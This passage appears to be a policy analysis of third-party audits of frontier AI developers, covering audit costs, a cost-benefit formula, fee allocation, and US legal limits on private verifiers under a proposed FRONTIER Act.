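Staffing is a more useful starting point for estimating the cost. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work. METR's six people at Anthropic would do six person-years of work if they stayed for a full year. If each specialist costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, Apollo's project would cost $1 million and METR's $3 million. Secure equipment, computing and outside review might bring METR's to $5 million.

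The cost per specialist and the extra $2 million are guesses, so the true figure could easily be half or twice as much. A large team that judged whether safeguards were good enough would cost more than accountants who compared summaries with logs. Later audits should be somewhat cheaper if the same team returns, though experience with section 404(b) is a reason not to expect a large drop.

### When an audit pays for itself

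The next example is illustrative. Let C be the cost of the audit, L the loss from a catastrophe, and d the amount by which the audit lowers the chance of that loss. The audit pays for itself when:

d × L > C

A $5 million audit is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of a $1 billion loss by more than 0.5 percentage points. The state laws cover catastrophes that cause at least roughly $1 billion in property damage or 50 deaths. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so 50 deaths would count as a loss of at least $500 million.

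A $10 million audit has to lower the chance of a $1 billion loss by one percentage point to justify its price. If the loss is $10 billion, a $5 million audit has to lower the chance by only 0.05 percentage points. The audit's price may be uncertain by a factor of two or three, but the loss could be a hundred times larger than $1 billion, so the exact fee matters less than it might seem to.

An audit also cannot remove more risk than there was to begin with. The table shows what share of that risk a $5 million audit would have to remove.

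| Chance of the loss in a year without the audit | $1 billion loss | $10 billion loss | $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Cannot pay | Cannot pay | 50% |
| 0.1% | Cannot pay | 50% | 5% |
| 1% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

The result depends most on d, because it is the least certain input and could be zero. Suppose AI verifiers gave an early warning in 34 percent of cases, as the financial auditors did, and developers fixed everything the verifiers found. For a $1 billion loss, the audit would be worth its cost only if the chance of that loss without the audit were above about 1.5 percent a year. If developers ignored the findings, the audit would not be worth paying for at any price, however large the loss.

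A very large L can also make almost any audit look worthwhile. If L is $100 billion, the audit has to lower the chance of a catastrophe by only one in 20,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so supporters could justify a useless audit by imagining a worse disaster. They should have to show how the audit would prevent one, for example by finding tests that a developer left out and making the developer add safeguards before wider use.

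The formula also has to apply to each extra audit separately. Suppose Larkfield has a 2 percent chance of causing a $1 billion loss in a year, and an annual audit removes 30 percent of that risk. The chance falls by 0.6 percentage points, which is worth $6 million, so a $5 million audit is worth buying. If three more audits during the year would together remove another 10 percent of the original risk, that is worth $2 million, so they would have to cost less than about $670,000 each. A quick check of new logs might cost that little, but another full audit would cost more.

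The same money could do more at a riskier developer. If a second developer had a 6 percent chance of the same loss, an equally effective audit would be worth $18 million. This favors selective verification, although a regulator may not know which developer is riskier until someone has examined both.

### Who should pay

Developers should pay most of the recurring cost, because their models create the risk and most of the people at risk never agreed to it. The government should probably pay to write standards and accredit the first verifiers, which would benefit every developer that enters the market later.

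Even when a regulator does the checking, companies usually pay for much of the system. Businesses bore about 87 percent of the greenhouse gas rule's first-year costs and the public sector about 13 percent, according to GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency*.

A flat fee would burden the smallest developers most. A $5 million audit costs 1 percent of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 0.01 percent at one that earns $50 billion. Internal compliance spending followed the same pattern in Protiviti's survey, averaging $1.8 million at companies with more than $10 billion in revenue and $1 million to $1.3 million at companies with $1 billion to $10 billion.

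Spending on AI may be a fairer basis for the fee than revenue. A company that barely met the FRONTIER Act's test for compliance audits could have $50 million in revenue, so a $5 million audit would cost a tenth of its revenue. But the company would have spent $1 billion on AI over three years, so the audit would cost only 1.5 percent of a year's AI spending. If ten such audits cost $50 million in total and the industry spent $200 billion a year on AI, a levy proportional to spending would charge that company about $83,000.

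Thresholds work well when size is a good guide to harm. The EPA required reports from most facilities that emitted at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. A threshold of 10,000 tonnes would have roughly doubled the number of facilities reporting but covered only another 1 percent of national emissions.

The SEC is using similar reasoning for financial audits. Its *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) proposes raising the size threshold for the group of companies with the fullest reporting duties, generally to $2 billion in publicly held shares. Only companies in that group would still need the section 404(b) audit. About 81 percent of companies would fall below the new threshold, but their shares make up only about 6.5 percent of the market's publicly held shares by value, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*.

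Audit firms have more to lose from the change. Their industry body, the Center for Audit Quality, opposes the exemption and points out that about 60 percent of the companies that now need the audit would no longer need it. The SEC may issue final rules in early 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026).

Revenue is a much weaker guide to harm in AI. An investor can lose only what a company is worth, but a developer with few customers can still train a dangerous model. The SEC would also give newly listed companies, whatever their size, five years before the audit applied. That would be too long for AI, since a new developer could train several generations of models in that time.

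The compute threshold excludes most small companies, which cannot afford 10^26 operations. If a developer crosses it with little revenue, a lower fee and a narrower audit would be safer than an exemption. The verifier could check the logs of the developer's most dangerous tests and postpone reviewing its governance until the company has grown.

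## What administrative law allows agencies to hand to private verifiers

A legislature that pays for private verifiers must also decide what legal effect their findings will have. American law lets an agency rely heavily on outsiders for facts and advice, as long as a government official makes the decisions that bind a company. Agencies therefore have broad latitude to use private verifiers for recurring checks, but much less to let a verifier stop a release by itself.

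### When an agency should rely on third parties

The main federal guidance is the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), also known as Recommendation 2012-7. The Conference, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, based the recommendation on a report by the legal scholar Lesley McAllister. Agencies do not have to follow the recommendation, according to the Conference's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2013).

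Private bodies already assess imported food, children's products and medical devices under federal programmes. The Administrative Conference of the United States advises agencies to compare outside assessment with doing the work themselves before starting another such programme. An agency should consider whether verifiers can do the job reliably, how long the programme would take to set up, what companies would pay, and whether enough verifiers would enter the market. It also needs the capacity to supervise them.

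For AI, checking summaries against logs meets these conditions much better than an adequacy assessment does.

The Conference recommends more rigorous and independent checks where breaking the rules could do more harm. By that standard, a law meant to prevent mass-casualty attacks plainly warrants some of the most rigorous and independent checks. The Conference does not recommend how often to check, so its advice doesn't settle whether a verifier should examine every report.

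It also expects the agency to keep supervising verifiers. The agency might require them to send it their results directly and tell it when they will visit, so that its staff can attend. It might also recheck some assessments each year. It should answer public complaints and state when it will suspend or remove a verifier. The Illinois act provides for very little of this and requires neither accreditation nor rechecks.

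### The limit on private power

The private nondelegation doctrine bars giving private bodies unsupervised federal power. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces it to two cases about coal. In 1936, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners negotiate wages and hours that also bound smaller producers. Four years later, it upheld an amended law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change.

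The most important recent case is the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers’ Research et al* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires telecommunications companies to pay into a fund that helps keep services affordable. A private non-profit company estimates the fund's expenses and projects the companies' revenues, and the FCC uses those figures to set the contributions. The Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 because the FCC made the decisions and the private company gave only non-binding advice, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*.

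The challengers complained that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the company's work. The Court replied that the FCC's approval was sufficient, however freely given, because the recommendations could not take effect without it. An AI regulator with few staff could therefore probably approve nearly everything a verifier recommended without violating the Constitution, though that would be poor supervision.

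Appeals courts disagree about how much power private bodies may have to enforce the law. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation, can investigate, fine and sue people in thoroughbred racing without first asking the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In June 2026, the Fifth Circuit held that this gave the Authority too much power. The FTC could reverse a penalty later, but by then the penalty might already have taken effect, or the accused might have settled to avoid a harsher one.

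The Sixth Circuit upheld the same law. It noted that the Authority's penalties were subject to government review and that the FTC could write rules requiring the Authority to ask permission first. The challengers also had to show that the law was invalid in every application. In early September 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that Supreme Court petitions were pending in cases from both sides of the circuit split.

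This doctrine limits the federal government. A state audit law like the one in Illinois instead has to satisfy the state's own constitution and the federal guarantee of due process. Such a law could still violate due process if it gave a developer's competitors power over the developer.

### How much a verifier could decide

Suppose a verifier compares Larkfield's second-quarter summary with the company's logs and tells the Commerce Department that the summary left out the fifth test. This is the safest arrangement legally, because the verifier only supplies evidence and Commerce decides what to do.

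A law could go further and require Commerce to open a review whenever a verifier considers Larkfield's safeguards inadequate. The verifier's opinion could then force Larkfield to spend a good deal of time and money, but only Commerce could order the company to change anything. *Consumers' Research* supports this arrangement fairly strongly.

Forbidding Larkfield to release a model until a verifier approved it would be much riskier. The verifier's refusal would stop the release without a decision by any official. Letting Larkfield appeal to Commerce might satisfy the Sixth Circuit but probably not the Fifth, since the company would lose sales while it waited.

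Manufacturers must already have private laboratories test many children's products before sale, and supporters of a veto could cite this as a precedent. But those laboratories check things like lead content against limits set by the government. A verifier needs far more judgement to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable.

A safer law would treat the verifier's refusal as a recommendation and give Commerce, say, five working days to confirm or reject it. It would also have to let the release go ahead if Commerce missed the deadline, because otherwise the verifier's refusal alone would block it.

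### The IVO's place under the FRONTIER Act

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, an IVO's opinion can start a government review but cannot stop a model. If the IVO refers an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, the Secretary decides whether to suspend or restrict the model:

- The Secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
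- The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding.
- A federal court in Washington, D.C., can set aside a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful. Before then, courts can hear only constitutional claims.

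A 45-day suspension could cost a developer substantial sales before a court could review the evidence. That may be a reason for earlier review, but it is not a private delegation problem, because a government official makes the decision.

The IVO has less power over ordinary weaknesses, because the bill does not expressly require a developer to adopt the IVO's recommended corrections. If Commerce later made the recommendations binding, it should have to approve each one first.

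The Fifth Circuit might be more concerned about the IVO's right to demand records and interviews, because the court regards investigation as a government function. But the IVO cannot fine or sue anyone, and Commerce approves its methods when it grants a licence. The bill therefore seems likely to survive a challenge, although no court has considered an arrangement quite like it.

Congress must also give Commerce itself enough guidance. The bill's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is vague but probably specific enough. The Supreme Court (2025) noted that only two laws had ever failed this requirement, and that it had upheld a law telling an agency to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". The Court also allowed Congress to let the FCC's duties evolve with technology, which is helpful for a law about AI.

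### Compelled speech

A developer could object that the First Amendment protects it from being forced to speak. Larkfield, for example, must regularly report on the dangers of its own models.

This objection has had some success against other technology laws. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in California, ruled against parts of two California laws at an early stage of litigation. One required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The other required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The court thought both requirements probably compelled companies to give opinions on controversial subjects.

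Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court has let governments require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their own products and services if the requirement serves a legitimate purpose and is not unduly burdensome. A developer's statement that it ran four cyberattack tests seems to qualify, but a statement that the remaining risk is acceptable is closer to the compelled opinions that troubled the Ninth Circuit.

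Checking a factual report adds little to what the law requires Larkfield to say. The requirement that Larkfield publish the results is more vulnerable to legal challenge, because Larkfield might have to post a critic's conclusions on its own website. New York's proposed amendment largely avoids this problem by having the verifier publish the summary.

It is still unclear how courts would treat statements about catastrophic AI risk. A legislature could reduce the legal risk by requiring developers to report test results, methods and safeguards, and leaving judgements about acceptable risk to the verifier or regulator.

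### Searches without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors generally needed a warrant to enter a workplace if the employer refused entry. Using a private verifier may not avoid the Amendment's limits, because in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) the Court applied it to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules.

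But inspectors can get a warrant for a routine inspection without evidence of wrongdoing if they show that they chose the business under a neutral plan. This makes recurring or random checks easier to defend than an official's unexplained decision to visit Larkfield. An incident or a credible whistleblower could also justify a visit.

Agencies can often demand records without a warrant, but the company must usually have a chance to object before it faces a penalty for refusing. The Supreme Court applied that principle in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), when it struck down a law that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but the Court had recognized only four by then: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. Frontier AI developers probably would not qualify yet, because they have a short history of regulation.

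The FRONTIER Act would give an IVO access to records, staff and systems, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for a developer that refused. A court would have to impose the penalty, but a developer might drop a reasonable objection rather than risk months of fines. Congress could fix this by letting a judge settle access disputes within a few days and suspending penalties in the meantime. Courts have yet to decide how these rules apply to a private verifier at an AI developer.

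### Loss of trade secrets

A trade secret can lose its value once competitors know it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might have to compensate a company for revealing its trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential. In 2002, the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led to publication of the ingredients in each brand of cigarettes.

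Larkfield would have a much weaker claim for compensation if the law limited who could see its test methods, banned their use for anything but verification and punished leaks, because showing a secret to a verifier who must keep it is very different from publishing it. It is harder to predict how well those protections would work every quarter for years.

xAI brought both trade-secret and speech objections against another California law in December 2025. That law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, so even a final ruling would not settle what a developer must show a verifier in confidence.

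The FRONTIER Act lets developers impose narrowly tailored confidentiality requirements on an IVO. It also exempts the IVO's reports and supporting materials from federal public-records requests. But the exemption does not cover quarterly summaries, incident reports or the unredacted documents that developers send Commerce under section 4. An existing exemption for confidential business information would probably protect much of this material, but an explicit exemption in the bill would be simpler.

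State attorneys general could also opt in to receive IVO reports, but the new exemption applies only to the federal public-records law. Commerce would have to write rules to protect trade secrets, and those rules should also cover the states' copies.

### What a verified report should be worth

Developers will probably want some legal protection in return for repeated audits. The FRONTIER Act gives immunity to the IVO but not to the developer. A favorable report might still help Larkfield defend itself, because state laws excuse statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Larkfield could point out that a competent outsider had examined the same evidence and agreed.

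A sensible law would let a developer use the report as evidence of reasonable care, but only on the points the verifier checked. If the verifier confirmed that Larkfield followed its framework, the report would not be evidence that the framework was adequate. If Larkfield had hidden the fifth test, it should get no protection. Complete immunity would be too generous, because a verifier may have examined only a sample.

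Commerce must be free to disagree with an IVO, or the IVO would in effect be making the decision. But Commerce would need to explain why it disagreed, because courts can overturn an agency's decision if it ignores important evidence. It could not, for example, suspend a model without addressing an IVO's favorable report.

Now that *Chevron* has been overruled, courts would decide for themselves what the statute means and would not have to accept the IVO's or Commerce's interpretation.

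Larkfield probably could not challenge an unfavorable report under administrative law until Commerce acted on it, since a private report is not usually a final agency decision. The FRONTIER Act does not create a formal appeal to Commerce against an IVO's report. But the IVO's immunity covers only claims connected with a catastrophe, so a developer might try to sue for sales it lost because of a careless report. A quick correction procedure would be better than such lawsuits, which could make verifiers reluctant to report problems if they feared being sued.

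Members of the public would find it harder to challenge a report, because they would usually have to show that it had injured them personally, and courts rarely order an agency to take enforcement action. The Administrative Conference of the United States recommends a complaint procedure, which would be more useful to most people than a theoretical right to sue. The FRONTIER Act lets the public report critical safety incidents but does not require Commerce to review those reports.

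### The federal override of state audit laws

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding catastrophic-risk disclosures, third-party audits or incident reporting. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulated AI model development, but that override would have expired after three years. Section 9 covers narrower subjects but has no expiry date.

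The word "new" could cause a dispute, because Illinois might argue that its audit duty is not new if the duty took effect before the federal law. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office weakens that argument by naming the existing state laws as targets. But judges may give the text more weight than the summary, so Congress should say clearly whether it means to override existing duties.

States might lose the power to enforce some duties before the federal replacements begin, because Section 9 has no delayed start. The federal framework and audit duties would begin at least a year after enactment, and Commerce would have up to 180 days to set up its system for incident reports. Congress could easily avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal equivalent starts.

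States could still enforce general laws against fraud and set rules for the AI systems their own agencies buy. Illinois might therefore try to require an annual audit from any developer that sells to the state. A developer would probably object that this was the old audit law in another form, but the bill expressly protects state procurement rules.

If Congress removed section 9, developers might still need a separate Illinois audit. The federal compliance audit covers only a developer's framework, so it might not meet Illinois's conditions for accepting an equivalent federal law.

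### One audit for several regulators

The Administrative Conference of the United States suggests that a single assessment could satisfy several regulators, which would avoid much of the cost of duplicate audits.

Larkfield's verifier could gather the evidence once, then write a separate conclusion for each law. It would have to qualify under every law and cover the periods each one required. Its contract would also have to let it share evidence with each regulator, because standard confidentiality terms might prevent this. Using international accreditation standards could make the work acceptable abroad, but only if the foreign regulator agreed to recognize it.

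Each regulator should remain free to reject the verifier's conclusions or ask for more evidence. One missed test in a shared audit could mislead every regulator at once, so regulators should use some of the money they save by sharing to have a different team recheck a sample.
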